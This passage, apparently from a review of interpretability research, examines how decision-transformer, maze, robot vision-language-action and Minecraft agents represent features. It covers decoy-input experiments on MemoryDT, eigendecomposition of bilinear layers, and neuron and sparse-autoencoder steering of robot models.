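A simple arrangement of vectors would produce this flip. Suppose the key has the vector p at (2,6) and q at (4,2), the ball has −p and −q at the same positions, and p and q are equally long and 60 degrees apart. PCA then returns the directions of p + q and p − q, which explain 75% and 25% of the variance. On p + q, the key scores positive at both positions and the ball scores negative. On p − q, the key scores positive at the start and negative on looking back, and the ball does the reverse.

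In this arrangement, p − q is what remains after PCA has removed the shared part, and the model might read p and q separately and never use their difference. SVD of an attention or feed-forward matrix also forces its terms to be perpendicular, so the same doubt applies to its later terms. But the arrangement doesn't fully explain MemoryDT's second component, because keys and balls at (3,4) also score noticeably on it, while those at (4,3), right next to the look-back square, hardly score at all.

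### Decoys

A clear geometric pattern doesn't prove that the model relies on it. *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (2025) is a later statistical study of embeddings in a variant called the Elastic Decision Transformer. It found that extra rewards for curiosity-like behaviour change the embeddings' geometry in ways that correlate with better policies. Bloom and Bailey instead tested for causation by changing the input.

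If the instruction feature is a sum over everything in view, other objects should be able to cancel or reverse the real instruction's contribution. Suppose a key at (2,6) contributes +1, and a ball contributes −1 at either (0,5) or (4,2). Adding one of these balls to the first observation brings the total to 0, and adding both brings it to −1, the value for an instruction that really is a ball. No training episode contained such an observation.

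They tested this at the point where the agent has walked four steps and has to turn, with all four layouts and requested returns of 0.892 and 0. In each of the eight cases, they compared five versions of the first observation:

- the original
- the original with the instruction swapped for the other object
- the original plus a decoy, the object opposite to the instruction, at (0,5)
- the original plus a decoy at (4,2)
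- the original plus both decoys

(In this list, their post has (2,4) for the second decoy's square, but its results and figures have (4,2), the square in their prediction.) They added only the vector for the object, without one for its colour. With D for the logit of left minus that of right, the score of a version is

(D_version − D_original) / (D_swapped − D_original)

so 0 means no effect, and 1 means the same effect as swapping the instruction.

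With both decoys, most scores were between about 0.80 and 0.90, and the best was 0.92. Bloom and Bailey measured the instruction feature in the edited observations and found that two decoys had not moved it as far as a real swap, which may explain the shortfall.

Single decoys were less predictable. If the effects added up, each decoy alone should have had about half the effect of both together, and this was roughly true in about half the cases. In others a single decoy did almost nothing. The effect also depended on which of the two squares held the decoy. With a ball as the instruction, the ball as the left target and a requested return of 0, a key at (0,5) had 0.43 of the effect of both decoys together, and a key at (4,2) had only 0.03.

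One possible reason is that the model does not always respond linearly to the feature. When Bloom and Bailey plotted D against the feature's strength, the curve looked nearly S-shaped in some cases and roughly straight in others. On a steep S-curve, a decoy that takes the feature just past the threshold has a large effect, while a slightly weaker one has almost none. Bloom and Bailey suggested that different mechanisms may operate in different layouts.

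The choice of decoys has a parallel in research on image classifiers. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proved that in a linear network, the most efficient small perturbation changes each input in proportion to the dot product of its embedding with the direction one wants to move along. A feature map displays these dot products. In their synthetic tests, attacks found by an optimiser had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with this prediction. Bloom and Bailey could only switch inputs on or off, so they picked two with large values on the map.

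None of the five versions had a decoy on a square where the map is close to zero. Such a decoy should fail, but without testing it, we can't rule out that an extra ball anywhere in the first observation counts against a key.

### Setting the feature by hand

A more direct test leaves the objects alone and changes only the feature. If f is the instruction direction, scaled to length 1, and x is the token of the first observation, then

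x′ = x + (c − f · x) f

has the value c along f and is otherwise identical to x. Bloom and Bailey varied the feature in this way and plotted D for each of the eight cases. The curves closely resembled those from the decoys and were cleaner.

This shows that changing one direction in one token is enough to change the agent's turn, which the supposition about extra balls can't explain. Bloom and Bailey went further and took the resemblance to suggest that the feature "entirely explains" the decoy results. Confirming this would require another experiment, adding the decoys and then resetting the feature to its original value. If the decoys work only through f, the preference should return to what it was. The similar curves make this likely, but a decoy's vector also has parts outside f, which later layers might use.

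### When flipping the feature does not flip the turn

Reversing the instruction feature did not reverse the agent's preference when the requested return was 0.892 and the targets were in the order Key-Ball. Bloom and Bailey concluded that MemoryDT does not quite implement the exclusive-or, and left finding the reason to later work.

The look back probably explains this failure. If Key-Ball means that the key is on the left, this is the layout in which the model turns round to check the instruction. When the instruction is a ball, the model turns right because the ball is there. When the instruction is a key, it also leans right, because two right turns bring the instruction back into view. The patching results are consistent with this explanation, since D is −8.275 for the ball and −0.066 for the key, and negative values favour right. The instruction feature changes D by about eight logits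 here without changing its sign.

A researcher who checked only whether the chosen action changed would have missed this effect. The left-minus-right difference also poorly summarizes a model that has a third option, such as going back to look.

### A second model

The decoys also worked on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant that Bloom and Bailey trained on the same data with a different kind of feed-forward layer. Two decoys together came closer to the effect of a real swap than they had in MemoryDT, and sometimes exceeded it. Single decoys again varied in effect, and in the layout with the scores of 0.43 and 0.03, a key at (0,5) again had the stronger effect.

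Bloom and Bailey took this as a sign that the decoys exploit a meaningful property of the data rather than a quirk of one set of weights, though they admitted that transfer between such similar models was unsurprising. Stevinson and colleagues' work on classifiers weakens the inference further. They found that the share of attacks that transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature geometry became more alike, even though the attacks exploited interference between unrelated classes. Transfer therefore indicates that two models arrange their features similarly, whether or not the arrangement is meaningful. MemoryDT's feature map is better evidence of a meaningful property, because its large values fall on squares where the instruction can appear.

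The decoys also led Bloom and Bailey to question a claim from earlier research that more interpretable networks are harder to fool, and vice versa. MemoryDT is easy to fool because it simply adds up the evidence for a key and for a ball. To resist the decoys, it would have to detect that two of the three instructions are impossible, which would require a more complex mechanism and make it harder to interpret. Bloom and Bailey offered this as weak evidence that interpretability and robustness need not increase together.

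### From MemoryDT to language models

Bloom and Bailey hoped that their results would help explain language models, but they ran no experiments on any. Researchers add steering vectors to a language model's activations to change what it writes, and these vectors tend to work better when they are the difference between two prompts' activations than when they come from a single prompt. Bloom and Bailey suggested that this may be because the model stores opposites along one line, as MemoryDT does with keys and balls, so steering has to cancel what is already there. They also speculated that some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, might reverse a feature through many weak contributions, perhaps 20 where MemoryDT needed two.

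A commenter on *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* doubted that a toy model was relevant to alignment. Bloom replied that the model has over a million parameters and shares its architecture and much of its training method with language models. He expected the approach to stay mostly the same for larger models, with sparse autoencoders finding the features. He was less sure that setting a feature by hand would work there, because features in larger models may not be perpendicular to each other, or may not be single directions.

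His next project gave some grounds for that caution. He and Matthew Watkins found directions in the token embeddings of the language model GPT-J that encode which letters a word contains. To their surprise, when they deleted a letter from a word's embedding, the model predicted letters that come later in the same word. Bloom concluded in his Manifund update that identifying a concept in a model does not tell us what will happen when we change it. He then moved to sparse autoencoders for language models before working out which of MemoryDT's heads and neurons turn the instruction feature into a choice of left or right.

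## 2024: eigenvectors of bilinear layers in a maze-solving agent

MemoryDT's turn at the end of the corridor depends on how two facts combine. A feed-forward layer can compute such a rule with its nonlinearity, but an SVD of the layer's matrices doesn't show it. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed replacing the layer with a bilinear one, which multiplies its inputs in pairs, an operation that linear algebra can describe exactly. Researchers tried bilinear layers in image classifiers and small language models, and in late 2024 in an agent that looks for cheese in a maze.

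### The obstacle in an ordinary layer

The first half of an ordinary feed-forward layer computes σ(Wx), where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Sharkey rewrote this as

σ(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ Wx

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For ReLU, m(x) is a list of ones and zeros that indicates which neurons are active. If we had a simple formula for m(x), the rest would be linear. But in general the only formula for its i-th entry is σ(Wx)ᵢ/(Wx)ᵢ, so one has to run the layer to find out what the layer does.

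The effect of one input feature can therefore depend on all the others at once. Twenty features that are each present or absent have about a million combinations but only 190 pairs. One also cannot rotate the neurons into more convenient directions, as one can with the residual stream, because σ acts on each neuron separately.

A bilinear layer replaces m(x) with a second linear map:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

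An output matrix W_out then maps g(x) back to the stream. The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the output, but features interact only in pairs. The layer is a simplified version of the gated linear unit, (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), which many current language models use.

### From weights to eigenvectors

To analyze the layer, one first chooses an output direction u, such as the preference direction right minus left. Let wₖ and vₖ be the rows of W and V for neuron k, and let cₖ be the dot product of u with that neuron's column of W_out. The layer's output along u is

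Σₖ cₖ (wₖ · x)(vₖ · x) = xᵀ (Σₖ cₖ wₖvₖᵀ) x

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix in brackets is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. Because xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of this entry and its mirror image matters, so we can replace both with their average:

Q = ½ Σₖ cₖ (wₖvₖᵀ + vₖwₖᵀ)

This symmetric matrix is the interaction matrix for u. Every symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ of length 1 with real eigenvalues λᵢ, so

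xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

Each term now depends on a single direction, with no products of different inputs. The SVD of Q gives the same terms, with singular values |λᵢ|, so keeping the terms with the largest |λᵢ| gives the best low-rank approximation.

Because the input's dot product with each eigenvector is squared, x and −x have the same effect. In GPT-2's attention heads, by contrast, the two ends of a singular vector had opposite effects, such as promoting "fire" or "ice". A term with a positive eigenvalue can only push the output towards u, and a term with a negative eigenvalue can only push it away.

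### The exclusive-or, solved with one neuron

Let a and b again be +1 or −1, with a right turn correct if they are equal and a left turn if they differ. For the input x = (a, b), a single bilinear neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) outputs the product ab. If the neuron writes this output along the right-minus-left direction, the agent always turns correctly.

The matrix wvᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so Q has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). It sends (1, 1) to (½, ½) and (1, −1) to (−½, ½). The eigenvalues are therefore ½ and −½, and the sum of the two terms is

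ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4

| a | b | Term for (1, 1) | Term for (1, −1) | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

One eigenvector responds when the inputs match, and the other when they differ. Separate SVDs of W and V would show only that one matrix reads a and the other reads b.

A single bilinear neuron has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, one positive and one negative, because its Q is built from only two vectors, w and v.

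### Digits and short stories

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the method on networks with one bilinear layer that classify handwritten digits. They used each digit's unembedding vector as u. For each digit, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors, drawn as images, matched the top horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. The top eigenvectors of networks from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

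A few eigenvectors are enough to classify the digits. In an earlier version of the work, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a network of width 300 and lost less than 1% in accuracy. But training affects how readable the eigenvector images are. Without noise added to the training images, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge.

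In a stronger test with a known answer, a network had to output "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The decomposition of true minus false had one large eigenvalue, 0.19, and no other above 0.04 in magnitude. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue showed the hidden picture. Other researchers had solved this puzzle for an ordinary network, but they needed the training data and a hint. The task suits the method unusually well, because a squared dot product is the same for a picture and its negative.

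For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on simple children's stories. Deep inside such a model, no unembedding vector is a natural choice for u, so they took output directions from sparse autoencoders. One feature, "not good", was active after negations and promoted positive words. Its interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal and opposite because the feature, like the exclusive-or, depends on a product, in this case of a negation and a negative sentiment. The terms for these two eigenvalues alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, and of 0.76 across only the cases where the feature was active.

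They picked that example by hand, but they also measured many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These numbers depend heavily on the autoencoder. In one comparison, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. A low correlation may therefore reflect a poor choice of u rather than a complicated layer.

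The bilinear models performed almost as well as standard ones. With the same amount of data, a bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, while a model with SwiGLU, a popular gated layer, reached 1.321. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear model's loss. With the same training time, the bilinear model's loss was 1.337 and the SwiGLU model's was 1.336.

### A convolutional agent and its cost in reward

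Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*. They used PPO to train an agent on the Maze game from Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. The agent is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching the only piece of cheese.

Oozeer and colleagues made the network, Bimpala, by simplifying IMPALA, a convolutional architecture from 2018, and replacing its ReLU layers with bilinear ones. Bimpala chooses actions from an image of the maze. The results concern a trained decision-maker, but unlike a decision transformer, Bimpala isn't a sequence model and has no attention heads, record of earlier steps or requested return, so applying the results to decision transformers requires an inference.

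On the easy levels of four Procgen games (Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball), Bimpala matched and sometimes exceeded the simplified ReLU network's reward, and it generally learned faster. However, it left more variance unexplained than the ReLU network. Because both networks were simplified, the comparison doesn't show how Bimpala would perform against the full IMPALA.

### Eigenfilters

A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image and takes the dot product of each filter with the patch beneath it. The image has several numbers, called channels, at each position. With 32 channels, for example, a 3 by 3 patch is a vector x of 288 numbers, and so is each filter.

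For each output channel, a bilinear convolution applies two filters and multiplies the results, so its output at any position is (w · x)(v · x). This is the same formula as before, but x is now a patch of the input, so the eigenvectors of Q are filters, which Oozeer and colleagues call eigenfilters. The layer applies the same filters at every position, so one set of eigenfilters covers the whole maze.

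The output direction u is now a combination of channels, and a concept such as "cheese here" doesn't come in that form. To find suitable directions, Oozeer and colleagues used SVD in three steps:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from a layer's activations. It has one weight for every channel at every position.
2. Arrange these weights in a matrix with a row for each channel and a column for each position, and compute its SVD. Each term pairs a combination of channels with a map of the maze.
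3. Use the top channel combinations as output directions for the preceding bilinear layer, and compute the eigenfilters for each.

The method applies SVD to the probe's weights and eigendecomposition to the agent's. It still needs some example data for the probe.

### The cheese detector

For the probes, they collected 2,000 mazes with the cheese at position (8, 14) and 2,000 with no cheese. Probes on the outputs of the network's residual blocks had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of at least 99.88%. A probe on the first convolution was also almost perfect, so the later layers don't need to compute the cheese's location.

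Probes on the bilinear convolutions inside the blocks scored between 0 and 69%. Always answering "cheese" would score 67% on an evenly split test set. Most of the information that a linear probe can use therefore seems to bypass these convolutions through the skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Every maze in the examples had its cheese at (8, 14) or had none, so it is unknown whether a probe would respond to cheese elsewhere.

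The top SVD term explained 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it took 16 terms to explain 90%. Oozeer and colleagues examined the top term's eigenfilters in the second bilinear convolution. The strongest positive eigenfilter responded to various patterns in the maze, but most strongly to the cheese. The strongest negative eigenfilter suppressed the other patterns but not the cheese response. Together they act as a cheese detector, although they account for only part of what the probe uses.

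They also found many nonzero eigenvalues for this channel combination but only two for any single channel, and concluded that single channels are an uninformative basis. However, this contrast follows from the algebra, because a single channel is one bilinear neuron and can never have more than two nonzero eigenvalues.

### Removing eigenfilters

To test what the agent needs, Oozeer and colleagues deleted all but the strongest eigenfilters of each channel and ran the agent in 20 fixed mazes, with a limit of 200 steps:

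| Layers edited | Eigenfilters kept per channel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolution | 0 | Solves the mazes, but takes more steps |
| Last convolution | 2 | Full performance |
| All convolutions | 0 | Fails |
| All convolutions | 1 | Solves the mazes, with some wrong moves |
| All convolutions | 2 | Full performance |

(The paper gives the number kept as 1 for both the failure and the partial success, but it describes the failure as the case with every convolution removed, so 0 is probably meant.)

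The row with one eigenfilter is more informative than the two rows with full performance, because it shows that the agent can still find the cheese after losing half of each channel's terms. The other two rows are not evidence of simplicity, since each channel has at most two eigenfilters and keeping two deletes nothing.

The best evidence for a simple structure comes from the layer just before the action logits. Oozeer and colleagues used the actions as output directions for this layer, much as one would in a decision transformer. Each action had one very large positive eigenvalue and many other sizeable ones. When they kept only the top eigenvector for each action, the agent's success rate stayed at nearly 100%. Success rate is a lenient measure, though, because the agent also solved mazes without its last convolution, and it doesn't account for detours.

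None of these tests specifically deleted the cheese eigenfilters. Doing so would show whether the mouse stops heading for the cheese, which we would want to know before calling the detector a cause of its behaviour. Oozeer and colleagues also had trouble interpreting eigenvectors without a probe, because the images that most activated them were usually uninformative.

### Must the network be bilinear from the start?

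The main objection is that the method works only on networks with bilinear layers, which hardly any widely used model has. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that gated layers with a nonlinearity remain the default, so a model with bilinear layers has to be trained from scratch.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and replied that one can convert an existing model. They took TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removed the nonlinearity from its gates while training it on 400 million more tokens. Its loss ended at 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that kept the nonlinearity, and the gap was still shrinking. The difference is small, but conversion produces a new model whose eigenvectors may not describe how the original worked. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check a model already in use.

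*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) leaves the network unchanged and derives formulas for the quadratic function that best approximates it, assuming normally distributed inputs. One can then compute the quadratic's eigenvectors. For a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. Belrose and Rigg also tested a linear approximation by removing its top four SVD directions from the images. This reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%, so the approximation had found directions that the network uses.

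The two-neuron ReLU layer from the earlier exclusive-or example shows why this can work. It outputs |a + b|, which equals (a + b)²/2 for all four inputs. This quadratic has a single eigenvector, (1, 1), which reveals the rule that was lost when multiplying W_out by W_in. But for a = b = 2, the layer outputs 4 while the quadratic gives 8, so the approximation's accuracy depends on how well the assumption about the inputs holds. MemoryDT's yes-or-no inputs are far from normally distributed.

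Another follow-up, *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), proposes a gate intended to keep the bilinear structure. Two others, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), fit quadratic features to a model's activations instead of its weights. The 2026 paper leaves causal tests of these features to future work.

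### Several layers and attention

Depth is a separate difficulty because the number of eigenvectors multiplies with each layer. One can treat each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before it, and so on back to the input. A purely bilinear network with MemoryDT's width of 256 and three layers could have up to 16.8 million eigenvectors for each action.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoided this growth by decomposing all layers jointly. In a three-layer classifier of house-number photographs, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. SVD of one layer at a time gave 83 to 229 effective dimensions at each point between layers, whereas the joint method gave 2 to 13. On these photographs, bilinear networks of one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate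 than ReLU networks, a larger gap than in the language models.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, extended the approach to attention. They replaced the softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns, which makes even a whole transformer a polynomial. Two such models can then be compared from their weights alone. In a bilinear image classifier, this comparison detected a backdoor that barely affected the outputs on clean images. They also trained a two-layer attention-only language model of this kind. They conceded that the method excludes most state-of-the-art architectures, but argued that multilinear models are useful test beds even if nobody adopts them at scale.

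That reply is stronger for gridworld agents than for large language models, because a model of MemoryDT's size takes little compute to retrain. Bloom and Bailey had already trained a version with gated feed-forward layers, and a bilinear version would differ only in lacking the gate's nonlinearity. The seven actions would provide output directions for the last layer. Earlier layers would still need directions from probes or autoencoders, and the decomposition would not cover the softmax in the attention heads unless it too were replaced.

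## 2024 to 2026: language-model methods on Minecraft, robot and other action models

Oozeer and colleagues had to train a new kind of network before they could interpret their maze agent's weights. Most larger action models have ordinary layers, and researchers have analyzed them mainly with methods developed for language models. Some of these methods need a vocabulary. Certain robot models keep the full vocabulary of the language model they were built from, but VPT, a Minecraft agent, outputs only key presses and mouse movements, and a decision transformer for a simulated robot outputs numbers.

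As with decision transformers, nobody appears to have published an SVD of the weights of VPT or any robot model. The closest work on robots projects single neurons onto the vocabulary, using the 2022 method.

### Robot models that kept their words

A vision-language-action model starts as a model that takes in images and text and outputs text. Its developers then train it to imitate recorded robot movements, given a camera image and an instruction such as "place penguin in basket". Two such models, OpenVLA (7 billion parameters) and π0-FAST (3 billion), output movements as action tokens, which take the place of some rarely used vocabulary entries. Software converts these tokens into motion. The unembedding still has a row for every word, although the finished model outputs only action tokens.

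In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used Geva and colleagues' word-list method for feed-forward neurons without changes. They preferred it to sparse autoencoders because it needs no training data, and open robot datasets are small.

They first checked whether output vectors still give meaningful word lists after robot training. They sampled ten output vectors from each of the 18 layers of a π0 model and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model it is built on, and looked for patterns in the words, using the same standard as Geva's students. Patterns were about equally common in both models. One vector in the robot model gave "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and another gave Spanish first names. The study did not include random vectors for comparison, but any tendency to see patterns in meaningless lists should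 affect both models about equally.

Action tokens were most common in the last layer, but they made up at least a few percent of the top tokens in every layer. Häon and colleagues concluded that training had repurposed fewer than a quarter of the neurons to predict actions. Further training on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, mostly changed which action tokens the vectors promoted and barely changed which words they promoted.

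### Turning up "slow"

To test whether the neurons affect motion, Häon and colleagues set chosen ones to a fixed activation α while the robot model ran. If neuron i normally has activation mᵢ and output vector oᵢ, the layer's output changes by

Σ (α − mᵢ) oᵢ

summed over the chosen neurons. This is a causal test of what the output vectors do. It doesn't show when the model would activate those neurons by itself.

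They ran OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-step tasks, with ten runs per task and setting. They picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons by hand for "fast" and "slow" and tried values of α from 2 to 20. On average across comparisons, the robot's hand moved 27.73% further with the fast group than with the slow group, and up to 148.54% further in some settings. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations, so at least one effect was negligible and in the wrong direction. Because they steered the robot in both conditions of each comparison, the averages don't show whether the fast group sped it up or the slow group slowed it down.

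In another test, they used a clustering algorithm to find neurons for "up". Activating those in the second half of the network displaced the hand by an average of 0.086 along the axis they measured, compared with 0.007 for those in the first half. This fits the decline in readability that Millidge and Black saw in GPT-2's early layers.

Häon and colleagues answered the question about "fast" and "slow" with experiments on a real robot arm, a UR5. They trained π0-FAST on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket, 25 at each of three heights, all with the same instruction. They trained a second model on 120 recordings of the arm moving a toy seal at three speeds. They then chose six neurons whose top tokens included words such as "low" or "slow", set their activations to 10, and compared ten runs of each version.

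Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons had no clear effect. Steering six random neurons also had little effect, and adding the words to the instruction had less effect than steering. In the speed test, the arm executed only the unsteered model's actions. The steered versions' actions were computed at each step but not executed, so the slow version never controlled a whole run.

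Häon and colleagues suggested that the model may already treat its normal motion as high and fast. That is possible, but a third of the height recordings were at medium height and a third were low, which should have left room to go higher. Another possible reason is that the "low" and "high" neurons represent height in general, so their words don't indicate which way they will move the arm. One of the "low" neurons has "low, high, low, high" at the top of its word list, and the list for one of the "high" neurons also includes "low" several times.

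### Later work with the same method

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) builds on Häon and colleagues' way of choosing neurons but argues that a neuron that correlates with a quantity spanning several time steps may not be able to control it. The model runs afresh at each step and sees only the current observation, so it cannot compute such a quantity in one pass. This objection is weaker for the length of a single movement, which one output already determines, than for something like smoothness.

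*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) also applies the method to robots that navigate by instructions. It clamps one group of neurons that represent the desired meaning and another group that represent the opposite meaning.

The 2022 SVD procedure could run on OpenVLA with few changes, because the writing directions of its attention heads can be projected onto words and action tokens together. It would work less well on the newer π0.5, where a separate network, the action expert, produces the movements. In both models, the reading directions would be harder to interpret, because much of the input is image patches, which have no fixed list of vectors. *From Weights to Concepts* suggests that the image encoder might be interpretable. In many of CLIP's heads, the reading and writing directions of a leading term match in meaning, and one head has separate directions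 for the letters C, M and S. OpenVLA and π0.5 use image encoders closely related to CLIP, but their attention weights are untested.

### Sparse autoencoders on robot activations

Most of the 2026 work on robot models decomposes activations instead of weights. A sparse autoencoder needs no vocabulary, but someone has to work out what each feature means, and researchers used video for this instead of word lists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) looked at the moments in robot recordings when a feature was active, and judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable.

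Most of these features were tied to particular scenes or recordings. A classifier trained on 30 hand-labelled features classified only 42 of OpenVLA's 9,389 features as general. For π0.5 trained on the more varied DROID data, the share was about 11%. Two general features passed a causal test on three tasks each. When Swann and colleagues strengthened a feature that is normally active just before a grasp, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. When they strengthened a feature for carrying, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination.

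Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, dispute that so few features are general. They blame Swann and colleagues' method, which averages all the tokens of a camera frame into one vector before training the autoencoder. They instead kept the tokens separate and fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "the gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active. The name then had to pass the same test on new starting positions and on a task not used to choose it.

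On OpenVLA, many autoencoder features passed this test, but no feed-forward neuron did. A neuron's word list is therefore a poor guide to what the robot is doing when the neuron is active. The result doesn't refute Häon and colleagues, who interpreted neurons' outputs, because a neuron that becomes active for several unrelated reasons can still push the arm in one consistent direction.

Ahmed and colleagues then clamped features for 14 directions of motion. For 12 of them, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. On π0.5, the same intervention moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping a feature that reliably predicted movement along +x cut the share of such steps from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 when random features were clamped. A singular vector's label could also get the sign of its effect wrong if it were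 based only on the situations in which the vector is active.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a different problem with averaging. They replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot worked. When the autoencoder used averaged tokens, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction error was at most 5%. Averaging made no difference to another model, SmolVLA. In the original OpenVLA, inserting an autoencoder at any layer but the last reduced success to zero, because a small error can turn one action token into another. Swann and colleagues avoided this problem by adding one feature's direction and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

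Grant and colleagues also describe an experiment from *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). Suppressing features aligned with events in the robot's behaviour made OpenVLA and π0.5 succeed less often. This shows that the features affect performance, but it doesn't show that their labels are correct.

### Stored but not used

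Probes need labels but not words, and they worked on robot models without modification. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues used linear probes to read action-relevant features, then made the smallest change that would move a feature to a desired value. This changed how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose, so the evidence for these features is causal.

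A probe alone can't establish that a model uses the information the probe finds. Grant and colleagues used probes to identify the type of instruction from the late layers of five robot models with over 99% accuracy. Yet a version of OpenVLA still completed 96% of one set of tasks when the instruction was blank, and π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 runs when told not to do it.

To find out what the activations control, Grant and colleagues recorded them during one task and copied them into the model during another, extending activation patching to a whole episode. In π0.5, the resulting movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties, compared with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. After recording activations on a real arm running π0.5, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and the patched robot went to the object's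 old position in all 50 trials.

They concluded that robot models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates. The patching experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks from the numbers, because they overwrote every action position in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. At that depth the model may have almost finished computing the movement, and the current scene has little chance to alter it. Without patching, the robot did go to the moved object. The experiment does establish that these late activations are enough to determine the movement.

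Action experts output movements rather than words, so they also need a replacement for the unembedding. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses an "action lens", a version of the logit lens that applies the model's own final readout to the activations of earlier layers. These models refine random numbers into a movement over several steps, so the lens shows which correction a middle layer would make at each step. Comparing different instructions in the same situation shows the layer at which the instruction begins to change the movement. The lens is descriptive. One could presumably apply the same readout to singular vectors of the action expert's weights, but this is untested.

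### VPT, a Minecraft agent without words

VPT is a 250-million-parameter model trained on 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos, then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It takes images as input and outputs key presses and mouse movements. Like a decision transformer, it predicts actions from a history, but it isn't given a requested return. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) investigates how VPT completes a task of three to ten minutes when its context covers only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

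Jucys and colleagues began by plotting attention weights, as researchers do for language models. Across the 64 heads, most attention went to the last three or four frames and to a few older key frames, such as one in which a block had just broken. They suggested that the agent uses the key frames to track which stage of the task it has reached, but called this speculative. When they reset the memory at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log. The agent therefore needs its memory, though this test doesn't show that it needs the key frames in particular.

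Language-model researchers can write prompts that isolate one behaviour. For VPT, Jucys and colleagues edited the input video instead. One attention head attended to every fourth frame, even when they showed the model the same still image 1,000 times. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on seeing the agent's swinging arm, whose animation also repeats every four frames.

They also set each of the 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, in every frame of a 300-frame episode. Removing an output changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain. They argued that the probability scale alone did not explain this, because log probabilities gave almost the same result.

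Log probabilities can still hide an output's contribution when the model is almost certain of an action. If the probability of attacking is 0.9999, lowering its logit by 1 relative to the alternatives reduces the probability to about 0.9997, and its logarithm hardly changes. At a probability of 0.5, the same change reduces it to 0.27. An output could therefore contribute equally in both cases but seem to matter only in the second, whereas the difference in logits would show its contribution in both. Sonia Joseph and colleagues used that measure in 2023 and found that one head in the first layer had a significant effect on attacking, though the agent completed its task just as well without that head.

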